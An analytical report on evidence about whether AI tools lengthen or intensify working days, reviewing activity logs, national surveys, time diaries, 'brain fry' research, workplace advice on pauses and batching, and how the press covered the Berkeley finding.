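Part-time work alone could produce much of the gap. Suppose AI has no effect on anyone's day, and that workdays span 8.5 hours for full-time staff and 4 hours for part-time staff. If a fifth of non-users work part-time, non-users average 7.6 hours. If only one in fifty AI users does, AI users average 8.4 hours. Their days would be almost 50 minutes longer on average, purely because part-time staff rarely use AI. ActivTrak may have adjusted for this, but the published figures don't show it.

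The company's other analyses show how much the results depend on who is in the sample. ActivTrak (2025) found that AI users' workdays were only 8 minutes longer than non-users'. *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026) followed 120,620 employees from late 2025 to mid-2026 and concluded that deep use of AI "drives shorter workdays". The 2 percent of employees who used AI most intensively had an average workday span of 6 hours and 46 minutes, compared with 7 hours and 5 minutes for less intensive daily users.

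Both of these averages are shorter than the 7.6 hours that ActivTrak reported for non-users in October, and much shorter than the 8 hours and 44 minutes it reported for the whole workforce in March. The July figures may not measure the full time from the start of the workday to its end, because AI users in that analysis had 6 hours and 34 minutes of productive time a day, which would leave most of them very little time for lunch and other breaks. If ActivTrak's baseline moves by more than an hour between analyses, a gap of 48 or 90 minutes between two groups is not strong evidence that AI had an effect.

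Even people within the company interpreted the July data differently. Altemus took the shorter days of the most intensive users as a sign of efficiency. Farris (2026), in *ActivTrak CEO*, stressed that the share of employees with "healthy" hours peaked at 75 percent among moderate users and was about 5 percentage points lower among both the most intensive users and people who barely used AI. Farris therefore advised companies against pushing everyone towards the most intensive use. Neither interpretation accounts for the possibility that the groups had different jobs.

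### Logs from software projects

Studies of programmers by independent researchers offer better evidence, because each change to shared code, called a commit, has a timestamp. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared commits that contained AI-written code with similar commits written by people. It found that 37.2 percent of the AI commits were made outside normal working hours, against 35.8 percent of the others, a difference of about one commit in 70. There was no consistent difference at weekends. The out-of-hours difference doesn't show whether programmers worked longer or just at different times.

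The study of 802 developers by He and colleagues is more informative because it follows the same people before and after they adopted AI. It also provides direct evidence that busy people adopt first. Before using any AI, early adopters already produced nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers. A simple comparison of users and non-users at this company would have made that existing difference look like an effect of AI.

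After adoption, the developers' daily span of activity grew by about 40 minutes, and their active weekend days rose from 0.3 to 0.6 a month. Active days and out-of-hours activity also increased at the same company. These changes are consistent with what Ranganathan and Ye describe, although the developers also had a target of doubling their output.

He and colleagues caution that timestamps overstate any change in working hours. One reason is that people who produce more leave more traces. If a developer's n recorded actions fall at random times in a working day of length L, the expected time between the first and the last is

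L × (n − 1) / (n + 1).

In an eight-hour day, four actions at random times span an average of 4 hours and 48 minutes, and five span 5 hours and 20 minutes. One extra action a day would lengthen the recorded span by 32 minutes even if the developer started and stopped work at the same times as before. AI clearly increased the number of recorded actions at this company, so this effect could account for much of the 40-minute increase. More frequent activity also makes weekend work more likely to appear in the records, and the recorded increase is only about one extra weekend day every three months.

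## What surveys and time diaries show

Researchers can use surveys to ask people what they did with the time AI saved them, which activity logs don't show. Time diaries cover the whole day, including hours away from a computer. Studies using these methods in South Korea, Denmark and the United States have had results ranging from more rest to longer workdays.

### Who keeps the saved time

Suh and Oh, two economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 workers aged 15 to 64 in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). They weighted the answers to represent the national workforce and found that 51.8 percent of workers had used generative AI for work, and 37.4 percent had done so in the previous week.

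Respondents reported how many hours they spent at work and how many of those they actually worked, leaving out breaks and idle time. They then chose their main tasks from a list and estimated how AI had changed the time each one took. Among people who had used AI in the previous week, working time had fallen by an average of 3.8 percent. Across all workers, including those who never used it, the reduction was 1.4 percent. A 3.8 percent reduction would save someone who actively works 36 hours a week about 82 minutes.

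Suh and Oh conclude that workers take this gain mainly as on-the-job leisure, but "mainly" is stronger than their figure supports. Leisure's share of users' time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week, so more than half of the 82 minutes must have gone elsewhere. People may also have gone home earlier, but Suh and Oh don't give a breakdown.

Respondents also rated how much they now produced, taking their output before AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was almost zero (0.008), so people who saved a lot of time did not report producing more than people who saved little. This doesn't show that output stayed the same. A surprisingly large share of users, 36.1 percent, said theirs had fallen. Some may have counted only what they wrote themselves, not what the AI wrote. Misunderstandings like this would push the correlation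 towards zero even if many people had used their saved time to produce more.

People who saved more time were also more satisfied with their work, even after Suh and Oh accounted for changes in output. Each additional 10 percentage points of time saved was associated with 0.39 points more satisfaction on a scale from −5 to +5. The average Korean user seems to have had a slightly easier workday, while the workers Ranganathan and Ye describe packed more work into theirs.

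Danish workers gave a very different account. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting, marketing, teaching and software development. Among chatbot users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and about 30 percent said they spent more time on the same tasks. Fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks or leisure time.

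The two surveys may disagree less than they seem to. The Danish percentages are shares of people rather than of minutes, and they add up to more than 100, so respondents could apparently choose several answers. Some may also have been reluctant to admit resting on paid time. The Korean estimate comes partly from questions about hours, which make this easier to admit. But if the Danish answers are even roughly right, most people kept their days as full as before.

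### Longer days in American diaries

Evidence from the United States suggests that working days got longer. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) analyzed American Time Use Survey responses from 124,385 people between 2004 and 2023. Respondents account for everything they did the previous day in 15-minute steps. Recalling yesterday is easier than estimating a typical week, but each person described only one day, so the diaries can't show how any individual's workday changed after AI arrived.

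The diaries also don't record whether anyone used AI, so Jiang and colleagues estimated each occupation's exposure to it. They selected about 9,000 of the most-cited AI patents and had one of OpenAI's GPT models rate how closely each patent matched the official list of tasks for each occupation. For each year, they added up an occupation's ratings for patents from the latest five years. Management analysts ranked near the top, and dancers and barbers near the bottom.

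This measure gives the same score to an accountant who uses a chatbot all day and an accountant who has never used one. It also covers image recognition, speech recognition and other kinds of AI. Only the last of the 20 years came after ChatGPT's release. Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences in how widely occupations use generative AI.

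Jiang and colleagues found that people in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking worked 2.25 hours more a week than people in one a quarter of the way up. Managers and analysts may always have worked long hours, so the researchers also looked at changes within the same occupation, which reduced the difference to 1.15 hours. The extra work mostly replaced relaxing, socializing and other leisure away from screens.

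To study the effect of ChatGPT's release, they compared 2022 with 2023 and used a separate rating of how much the chatbot could help with each occupation's tasks. The same step up the ranking was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week, which is implausibly large for ChatGPT's first year. If the share of people using it was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation, each additional user would have had to work 12.5 more hours a week to account for the gap. Something else must explain much of the difference, unless ChatGPT also lengthened the workdays of people who didn't use it.

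### Bargaining power and competition

Jiang and colleagues use an economic model to explain why a tool that saves time could lengthen the working day. In the model, a worker's pay is

α + βX,

where α is a fixed sum, X is her output and β is her share of it. If AI lets her produce more in an hour, each additional hour earns her more, which is a reason to work longer. But people who become better off usually want more free time, which is a reason to work less. The outcome depends on how much better off she becomes.

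That in turn depends on her alternatives. An employer only has to offer enough to keep her. If several companies want to hire her, she can demand much of the gain from AI and take some of it as time off. If one employer dominates the local market, it can hold down the fixed sum and keep most of the gain. Competition for customers matters too, because a company that has to pass savings on in lower prices has less to share with staff.

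To test this, the researchers ranked occupations by how much AI helps workers with their tasks rather than replacing them. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this ranking was associated with an average of 2.8 more hours of work a week. The increase was 2.9 hours smaller where employers had the most trouble keeping staff, measured by vacancies relative to jobs. It was only 0.75 hours smaller where employment was spread across many companies, and that result was barely significant. Where companies faced less competition for customers, the increase was 1.55 hours smaller on one measure and a statistically insignificant 0.6 hours smaller on the other. These results give some support to the argument about workers' bargaining power, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure.

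Monitoring is another possible reason for longer days. Among jobs that people could do from home, those most suited to AI surveillance had larger increases in hours after 2020. The same step up this surveillance ranking was associated with 2.2 more hours a week for employees, but with no clear change for the self-employed, who have no boss to monitor them.

Danish payroll records are hard to square with longer days.

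| Study | How the researchers measured AI | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and Oh, South Korea | People's reports of their own use | 3.8% less among users |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | People's reports of their own use, linked to payroll records | No effect on recorded hours |
| Jiang and colleagues, United States | Match between AI patents and an occupation's tasks | 2.25 hours a week more in highly exposed occupations |

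An effect of 2 percent, Humlum and Vestergaard's upper limit, would be about 44 minutes in Denmark's standard 37-hour week. Their main comparison, between users and non-users, would miss a change that affected both. But the 11 occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark stayed at about 20 percent. If people in those occupations had begun to work 10 percent longer, roughly the increase that Jiang and colleagues estimated for ChatGPT, the share would have risen to almost 22 percent.

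The Danish results also complicate the bargaining argument. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, estimated that workers received only 3 to 7 percent of their productivity gains as higher pay. According to the model, workers who get so little of the gain should work longer, but these workers did not. The gains may have been too small to change hours measurably. Payroll records may also miss salaried employees' unpaid evening work, which time diaries would include.

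### How large the savings are

In the earlier Danish version, users saved an average of 2.8 percent of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Experiments in some of the same occupations had found productivity gains of more than 15 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that the experiments concentrated on occupations where AI helps most and gave people better support than they usually get at work.

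Time savings also varied widely around the average. About half of the Korean users had saved almost no time, while a small group had saved more than 20 percent. Time spent on problem-solving and data analysis fell by 11.8 percent, but handling customer complaints was among the few tasks that took longer. For a typical user, a single task accounted for about 70 percent of the total time saved. AI seems to have sped up one part of the job for most people in these surveys, with little change to the rest.

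At Anthropic, some people reported spending much more time on tasks when they used Claude. Anthropic found that they often had to clean up Claude's code or work out what it did. Others spent longer because they kept going with problems they would once have abandoned, or tested their work more thoroughly. Additional time can therefore mean that Claude created extra work or that people chose to do more, and someone who reports it may be pleased with the result.

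### New tasks

In the 2024 survey, 12 percent of Danish chatbot users had new work because of AI, even where the employer did nothing to promote it. About 5 percent of users were doing more of the same tasks and 8 percent had entirely new ones. The share with entirely new tasks was about 17 percent in workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them or offered training.

These new tasks only partly resemble the task expansion that Ranganathan and Ye saw. About 42 percent involved producing content, such as drafting text or developing ideas. Another 35 percent involved checking AI output or making sure that people used AI properly, and 26 percent involved fitting the tools into existing work, for example by writing a policy on their use. The last two kinds of task exist only because of AI, whereas a designer who starts writing code is taking on work that engineers already did before AI.

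AI also created work for 4 percent of non-users overall and 10 percent of teachers who had never tried a chatbot. These teachers mostly had to deal with their students' use of it, much as the engineers had to repair code their colleagues had written with AI. A survey of AI users alone would have missed this extra work.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that people who saved more time were more likely to have taken on new tasks. This fits the idea of a rebound, although ambition might explain both the time savings and the new tasks. The earnings of people who took on new tasks did not grow faster than those of comparable non-users.

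Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* came closer to measuring work that AI adds. It put new work at 27 percent of what Anthropic's staff did with Claude. The survey defined this as work no one would otherwise have done, which excludes tasks that moved from one colleague to another.

The 27 percent figure is imprecise because respondents chose from five ranges, starting with 0 to 20 percent. If Anthropic calculated the average from the middle of each range, a respondent for whom Claude had created no new work would have counted as 10 percent. The true average of people's estimates could then be between 17 and 37 percent. Records of employees' work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, offer a partial check. In 8.6 percent of tasks, employees fixed minor annoyances that people said they would normally have put off.

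### How typical the company was

AI use is patchy within most American occupations, and Bick and colleagues call it "widespread but shallow". The company that Ranganathan and Ye studied was therefore probably far from typical. People in several departments there used AI to write code, and some ran several agents at once.

The Danish survey gives an idea of how much an employer's policy affects chatbot use. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 percent of workers had used one for work at least once and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers supplied a company chatbot but didn't encourage people to use it, 57 percent had tried one. This policy is the closest match to that of the American company, which offered subscriptions but didn't require employees to use them. Where employers combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training, 93 percent had tried one, but only 28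 percent used one daily.

As in the email trial, people with few AI-using colleagues would probably feel little of the pressure that Ranganathan and Ye describe. Heavy AI use across a whole workplace was still unusual in 2024 and 2025, when the Danish and Korean surveys took place, so those surveys could have found little intensification even if the Berkeley account was accurate.

### How strained AI users are

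None of these surveys measured exhaustion. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), from the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, asked about it more directly in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, which surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies. They define "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

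According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14 percent of AI users said they had ever experienced brain fry. A single episode was enough to count, and the other 86 percent did not report even one. ITPro reported large differences between occupations, with 26 percent in marketing, 19 percent in human resources, 18 percent in software development and about 9 percent in management and leadership. The exact order is uncertain because a sample of this size has a limited number of people from each occupation.

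Overseeing AI was the most tiring way to use it. Fortune (2026) gives the example of reading and interpreting text an AI has written, rather than letting an agent do administrative tasks. People whose work with AI required a lot of oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload. Those using several tools or supervising several agents were most at risk. This matches what Ranganathan and Ye heard from people who felt they were always juggling.

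Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* contains the most relevant result for the Berkeley study: employees who said AI had increased their workload also reported more cognitive strain. People who used a few AI tools reported productivity gains, but the gains shrank as they added more tools.

Other uses of AI were associated with less strain. CHRO Association, a professional body for heads of human resources, notes that some significantly reduced mental stress. The National CIO Review's *Brain Fry* explains that the researchers distinguish brain fry from burnout, treating it as a short-term strain on working memory and decision-making rather than chronic exhaustion. A person could therefore feel foggy after an afternoon of checking AI output and still feel less worn down by her job, because AI had taken over the parts she disliked. Headlines that treat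 the survey as evidence of an increase in burnout confuse burnout with brain fry.

### Why these surveys can't establish the cause

Bedard and colleagues conclude that brain fry can increase errors and lead people to quit. Among workers who reported it, 34 percent intended to leave their company, compared with 25 percent of the others. Even if every respondent used AI, only about 208 people reported brain fry. With that many, the 95 percent confidence interval for the nine-point difference would be roughly 2 to 16 points. The difference is probably not due to chance, but it could be small.

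Respondents took the survey only once, so it can't show whether brain fry or the desire to leave came first. Brain fry might make people want to leave, but people who already dislike their jobs may also find supervising AI more tiring, and those on understaffed teams could have both more AI to oversee and a reason to resign. Respondents also reported their own AI use and fatigue, so someone in a bad mood that day might have given gloomier answers to every question.

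As with ActivTrak's data, people who already work long hours may be more likely to use AI, and they may also be more tired. Suh and Oh found that every ten extra hours people worked per week were associated with a 2.3-point higher chance of using AI, after they accounted for occupation, income and education. More motivated people were also more likely to use it.

Danish earnings show how such a comparison can mislead. In 2024, chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users without encouragement, but payroll records from earlier years showed that the whole gap existed before ChatGPT. Without those records, a single survey would have suggested that AI raises pay. Bedard and colleagues have no such records of how tired their respondents were before they used AI. Surveying the same people before and after some of them began to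 supervise agents would be much more informative.

### Why the results differ

National differences explain part of the contrast. Suh and Oh think Korean workers rest more because salaried jobs often require a fixed amount of output, so workers who finish early gain little by doing more. Staff at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied had a long list of things they could build. Access to AI can't explain the difference, because Koreans use it at roughly twice the American rate. Denmark isn't an obvious case of strict employment law protecting workers either, since its companies can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones.

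People who fear for their jobs may find it harder to rest when AI saves them time. In the American data, workers in exposed occupations did not complain more about the risk of losing their jobs, but those data end in 2023 and leave out the technology sector. Jiang and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 layoffs at technology companies between January and July 2025, during the Berkeley fieldwork. Under the bargaining argument, software engineers' hours should rise only a little when they have good alternatives, as they usually do, and more after mass layoffs. None of the three studies of working time reports whether people with secure jobs rest more, so this explanation remains untested.

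Occupation matters because a rebound happens only when there is more useful work to do, which programmers usually have and many clerks don't. AI can also create the work that fills the saved time, as when a teacher has to check whether her students wrote their own essays. Averages across a workforce combine all these cases.

The studies probably differ most in how intensively people used AI. Someone who saves an hour a week with a chatbot has little time to fill and little output to supervise. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours even among daily users, which counts against a simple link between heavier use and longer days. But they studied chatbots in 2024, which mostly answered one request at a time, while some of the staff Ye observed in 2025 kept several agents running. People in the brain fry survey who supervised several agents worked more like those staff, and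 they were among those most at risk of mental fatigue.

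## The advice to managers and the evidence for it

Ranganathan and Ye advise companies against relying on employees to regulate themselves, which they write "isn't a winning strategy", even though employees take on the extra work voluntarily. They don't argue the point at length, but their findings support it. A prompt sent at lunch rarely felt like work, so people had no signal that they had reached a limit. Managers could easily miss the extra load too, because it was voluntary and looked like enthusiasm. And anyone who did slow down would still have seen colleagues producing prototypes in an afternoon.

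Older research on a software team supports the advice to managers. In *The time famine*, a nine-month field study, Perlow (1999) found that engineers struggled to finish their own work because colleagues kept interrupting them. An engineer who gets an immediate answer from a colleague saves time but interrupts the colleague's work. Perlow therefore criticized time-management advice aimed at individuals, since people who make the best use of their own time can leave the group worse off.

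Ranganathan and Ye want companies to develop an "AI practice", a set of norms and routines for how people use AI, when they should stop, and how far their work should expand as AI lets them do more. The three components they suggest are intentional pauses, sequencing and human grounding.

### Intentional pauses

Ranganathan and Ye found that work had crept into lunch breaks and other gaps in the day at the company they studied, and they worried that constant acceleration would weaken people's judgment. They recommend short, protected pauses for checking assumptions and taking in information. For example, a team would have to produce one counterargument and one explicit link to the company's goals before finalizing a major decision. A team about to release a feature that a designer prototyped in an afternoon would have to hear why customers might not want it and say which goal it served.

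Ranganathan and Ye did not test this rule. The closest experiment is *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, in which 297 American adults each wrote two professional briefs with AI. Before the AI drafted the first brief, a randomly chosen group had to specify the message, the reader and the desired outcome, and then break the task into parts. Nobody had these planning steps for the second brief.

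| | Group with planning steps | Group without |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Workload on first brief (1–10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Time on second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Workload on second brief (1–10) | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Remembered the first topic three days later | 65% | 46% |

The planning steps improved the briefs. An AI judge scored them 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale, and human raters found a larger advantage in a sample of 107 briefs. The group that had used the steps also wrote better second briefs, in about the same time as the others. The memory result is less certain because only 159 people answered the follow-up survey.

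But the planning steps made the first brief take 70 percent longer and feel more demanding. People who used them also rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control. These results are decent evidence that a structured pause can improve work, and some evidence that it doesn't relieve strain during the work. The planning steps also only loosely match the proposed rule, because participants planned at the start of a task and didn't have to argue against a decision they were about to make.

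Finding a counterargument is still work, unlike the lunch breaks that people at the company lost. Research on rest is more encouraging. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined experiments on breaks of up to ten minutes, with 2,335 participants in 22 samples. Breaks had small but clear effects, raising vigor by 0.36 standard deviations and reducing fatigue by 0.35. In a randomized study described in *Individual Determinants of Rest-Break Behavior in Occupational Settings*, surgeons who took several short breaks during a three-hour operation were less tired afterwards than those who took none.

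Breaks had no clear effect on performance overall, and their estimated effect after demanding mental tasks was close to zero. Albulescu and colleagues suggest that people may need more than ten minutes to recover from such tasks. In 19 of the 22 samples, the breaks were unrelated to work. The researchers also cite a study that linked work-related activities during breaks to lower well-being and worse sleep. A rule against prompting at lunch would therefore have better support than the decision pause and would address what Ye saw more directly.

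### Sequencing

Sequencing is meant to reduce the constant switching and checking that came with running several tasks at once. Ranganathan and Ye suggest delivering non-urgent notifications in batches, holding updates until a natural break in the work, and protecting periods of work from interruption. They did not test these measures at the company, but other researchers have tested similar ones.

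*Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomized trial with 237 smartphone users in India. For two weeks, an app delivered their notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day or not at all. People who received three batches a day unlocked their phones 37 times, compared with 57 for those with normal notifications. On seven-point scales, they rated their stress at 2.4 instead of 2.8 and their productivity at 4.9 instead of 4.4. Hourly batches made almost no difference. Turning notifications off completely made people more anxious, apparently because they feared missing something.

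A manager who batches updates every hour might therefore achieve very little. The trial covered all phone notifications, including messages from friends, and Fitz and colleagues left out the 31 percent of participants who answered too few surveys. They also describe a laboratory experiment that supports holding updates until a natural break. People interrupted by notifications at random moments felt more frustrated and more pressed for time than people who were not interrupted, but interruptions between tasks did not have this effect.

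The results were weaker when an employer introduced batching. *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?* (Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger, 2022) studied a Dutch financial company that asked some teams to check email only three times a day for a month. The company selected 112 workers and assigned whole teams to the two groups by location, not at random. Emotional exhaustion, the main component of burnout, fell by about 0.3 points more in the batching group on a seven-point scale. Only 53 people answered the surveys both before and after, and the difference was marginally significant. Two weeks later it had shrunk to 0.1 points, which could easily be chance.

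Batching helped least where people felt they had to reply quickly. The researchers' estimates imply that the benefit disappears for someone who rates this expectation at about 6 out of 7. This is a serious problem for the advice, because Ranganathan and Ye give rising expectations of speed a central place in their account. When Wijngaards and colleagues asked people why they had not kept to the three daily checks, 72 percent mentioned clients, 31 percent their own temptation and 28 percent colleagues.

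Perlow tested protected focus time with the 17 members of the software group she studied. In the first and third phases of her experiment, they had the same fixed quiet hours. In the second, they had set hours for interaction and kept the rest of the day quiet. After each phase, the engineers compared their productivity with what it had been before the experiment.

| Period | Rated their productivity above average |
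|---|---|
| First phase | 59% (10 people) |
| Second phase | 41% (7 people) |
| Third phase | 65% (11 people) |
| One month after the experiment | 47% (8 people) |

The group then launched its product on time for only the second time in the division's history, and the division's vice president credited the quiet hours. But six months after the launch, little of the effect remained. When the next product fell behind schedule, managers tried to bring quiet time back but failed. "We had no incentive to abide by quiet time," one engineer told Perlow. The company still rewarded people for individual heroics in a crisis, which kept the crises and interruptions going.

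AI agents are harder to batch than email, because an agent left alone may be stuck or heading in the wrong direction. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched their agents work to catch mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But watching often felt like a waste of time, and people who switched to something else lost their focus.

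Pu and colleagues then built a chat panel beside the agent where people could think through the same task while they waited. The 16 people who tested it felt less scattered and switched away less, but their perceived workload rose. An earlier interviewee had warned that "not every window of time needs to be filled with a system".

Better tools for supervising AI agents can also lead people to run more agents. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 developers a planning tool and a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. With these tools, the developers completed tickets (small units of programming work) 63 percent faster and reported less switching between tasks. However, they also supervised one more agent at peak, on average, and did not feel significantly more in control.

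In interviews before that experiment, a developer recalled the idle minutes programmers used to have while their code compiled. Now, the developer said, with questions coming from five or six agents, "it really becomes like you're doing full-time coding again". A team that batches its notifications could likewise lose the benefit to additional agents unless it also limits how many each person runs.

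### Human grounding

Ranganathan and Ye argue that AI lets people do more of their work alone, and that a chatbot offers a single blended perspective where colleagues would offer several. They recommend protecting time for brief check-ins, shared reflection and structured dialogue.

The study's own findings show only part of this problem. AI made designers and product managers less dependent on colleagues, but it gave engineers more contact with others, much of it requests for help. Engineers who have spent the day coaching colleagues may not want another conversation.

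The study did not test check-ins either, and the outside evidence is limited. Albulescu and colleagues cite research linking social breaks, such as contacting friends or family, to greater vitality, but a scheduled meeting with colleagues is quite different. The Procter & Gamble workshop offers little support for the claim about creativity, since a second person barely improved the proposals once AI was available.

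The engineers Perlow studied found their interactions disruptive but considered 96 percent of them helpful. This suggests that the timing of conversations matters at least as much as their number. Check-ins also reduce the hours available for focus time. A daily 15-minute check-in for ten people takes 12.5 hours of their combined time each week, almost a third of a full-time job. A team might therefore do better to replace an existing meeting with a check-in than to add another meeting.

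### What the advice leaves out

An AI practice is supposed to cover how work should and should not expand, but none of its three components limits expansion. The decision pause applies to major decisions, while jobs at the company grew through small experiments that nobody would have called decisions. Sequencing can control when an engineer hears about a designer's half-finished code, but it doesn't reduce how much of it she has to finish.

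This is a large gap, because task expansion and the resulting review burden are central to what the researchers saw. A more direct rule would specify who may hand code to engineers and what state it must be in. A company could base written rules on the conditions that reviewers gave Rahman and colleagues, such as an author who will answer questions. It could also count coaching and repairs as work when planning an engineer's week.

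Output targets can also make rules about the pace of work ineffective. At the company He and colleagues studied, management wanted twice as many pull requests per engineer, and protected focus time would not have changed that goal. Similarly, if workers absorb tasks that would once have justified a new hire, someone has to decide whether to hire that person or drop the tasks. The advice also omits pay, although someone who permanently takes on part of another job has a reasonable claim to higher pay.

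The advice is practical in that a team leader can introduce a pause or a quiet morning next week, but usually can't change pay or hire anyone. Small changes can also outlast the rule that prompted them. Two years after the launch, when quiet time was long gone, Perlow found that managers still interrupted engineers less often to check on their progress. But her study suggests that employees will abandon a rule about time if the company keeps rewarding them for breaking it.

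### Whether pauses slow work down

Ranganathan and Ye expect managers to worry about lost output. They reply that pauses "would not slow work overall" and that sequencing lets teams maintain throughput. Ye likewise told Counts that the intention is not to slow innovation. Ranganathan and Ye offer no measurements to show that output would not fall, but this could be true if pauses prevent enough wasted work.

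If five people spend ten minutes on a decision pause, it uses 50 minutes of working time. If one pause in ten changes the decision, each changed decision has to save at least 500 minutes, or more than eight hours, to make up for the time spent. That is plausible for a feature that nobody wanted and that would have taken a week to build, but not for a choice between two button colors. The rule would therefore have to apply only to decisions where a mistake could waste a lot of time.

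In the experiment with planning steps, the pause added over 11 minutes to the first brief and saved no time on the second. The better briefs might have saved somebody time later, for instance by needing fewer corrections, but the researchers did not follow them long enough to find out.

Whether sequencing slows work depends on whether slowness is measured by the worker's time or by when the task is finished. If a programmer checks her agents every two hours, and one of them gets stuck soon after each of three checks, it will be idle for almost six hours in total. She may lose no working time, because she is doing something else, but the task finishes much later. Throughput is maintained only if nobody else needs the result in the meantime.

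The advice also promises less overload with no loss of output, and these goals can conflict. If the same people finish the same amount of work, their load can fall only if they waste less effort on switching between tasks, repairs and abandoned projects. Pauses may well reduce that waste. But if most of the extra work was useful, a team that wants relief has to do less of it or add people.

### A team that tests one rule

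A company could test whether a rule works by measuring a team's work. In a hypothetical team of four engineers, three designers, two product managers and a researcher, the engineers spend four weeks logging the hours they use to review and repair colleagues' code, including informal help. Every Friday the team counts its unfinished tasks, and the AI system counts prompts sent after seven in the evening, without recording names or contents.

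The team then works for another four weeks with only one rule changed. Nobody may start writing code that needs an engineer's review until an engineer has agreed to review it. The table shows two possible results.

| Weekly average for the team | Before | Less load | Hidden load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review and repair | 30 hours | 21 hours | 21 hours |
| Unfinished tasks on Friday | 40 | 34 | 52 |
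| Prompts after 7 p.m. | 50 | 35 | 80 |

Engineers spend nine fewer hours a week on review in both cases. In the first, people start fewer things, finish more of what they start, and work less in the evening. In the second, designers build as much as before, but their code piles up while they wait for an engineer to agree, and they try to fix it themselves at night. A manager who looked only at review hours would consider both cases successful.

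Even a fall in all three numbers could be misleading. Engineers might be approving code without reading it properly, or helping colleagues at their desks without logging the time. People might have moved their evening prompts to personal accounts, especially if they thought a manager was judging them by the count. The team should therefore also track faults found after release, count finished tasks, and ask everyone once a week how tired they are and how much work they did that the log missed. If finished tasks fall along with everything else, the relief has come from doing less, which may be worthwhile but isn't what Ranganathan and Ye promise.

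Four weeks is a short time. If review hours normally vary by about six hours from week to week, a fall of four hours could easily be chance, and even a fall of nine would suggest an effect without proving it. A product launch or a holiday could cause either fall. The team could lift the rule for four weeks and then bring it back, much as Perlow repeated her first phase to see whether the initial enthusiasm had worn off. It should also measure again after six months, because the benefits of email batching had largely gone within two weeks of the Dutch experiment, and quiet time lasted only a little longer.

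## How the press carried and changed the finding

Ranganathan and Ye published their article on 9 February 2026. Willison (2026) linked to it on his blog at 4:43 that afternoon, apparently after seeing it in a thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

Business outlets followed on Tuesday. Fortune covered the study in *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and Entrepreneur summarized it in *New Alarming Study Reveals AI Is Making Us Work More, Not Less* (Small, 2026). Axios published *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) the same day.

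Some outlets abroad based their coverage on other outlets' reports. Digital Today, in South Korea, relayed a 10 February report from the technology site TechCrunch. Inshorts' *AI is increasing workloads and causing burnout* (2026), from an Indian news app, condensed another outlet's story two days later. In Sweden, Jacobs (2026) drew partly on the Norwegian outlet Nettavisen for *AI skulle spara tid* ("AI was supposed to save time"), published on 1 August. The Straits Times, in Singapore, discussed the study in an opinion piece on 24 June, and the study also reached readers in Australia, Canada and Germany.

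Some articles on the same theme don't mention the Berkeley study. One is Huxiu's Chinese article *AI让人活得更累了* (2026), whose title means roughly "AI makes life more tiring". It discusses burnout, brain fry and rising expectations, and draws on Asana, BetterUp, Boston Consulting Group and Microsoft.

### Why developers took it up

Programmers could recognize their own work in the article's descriptions of vibe-coding, pull requests and parallel agents. Willison, who found that running several projects at once tired him within an hour or two, thought AI had "disrupted decades of existing intuition about sustainable working practices". Experienced programmers know roughly how much they can do in a day before they get careless. But they learned this when they spent much of their time writing code, so it may be a poor guide to a day spent mostly making decisions and checking work.

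Other programmers described similar problems that month. Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, cites Francesco Bonacci, the founder of Cua AI, who warned of "vibe coding paralysis", in which a person starts so many projects with AI that they can't finish or make sense of them. Steve Yegge, a longtime programming blogger, compared AI to an "energy vampire" from a television comedy. Bonacci's complaint differs slightly from the Berkeley finding. He argued that scattered attention makes people finish less, whereas Ranganathan and Ye describe staff who got more done but were worse off in other ways.

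In the tianpan.co forum thread *UC Berkeley Study*, one poster who claims to be a senior engineer complains of explicit pressure and says every time estimate gets the reply "but can't you use AI to speed it up?" The posters are anonymous, so nobody can check their jobs or their figures.

These reactions make the account more believable for software work, but they can't show how common the problem is, because programmers who use AI to finish early and then stop working have little reason to write about it.

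### How the qualifications dropped out

The article contained three qualifications: the research was in progress, it took place at one company, and workload creep "can" lead to burnout. None of them is in the title, *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, so reporters who generalized were partly following Harvard Business Review. The article's later reference to burnout as "the cumulative effect" also gave them some grounds for treating burnout as a result.

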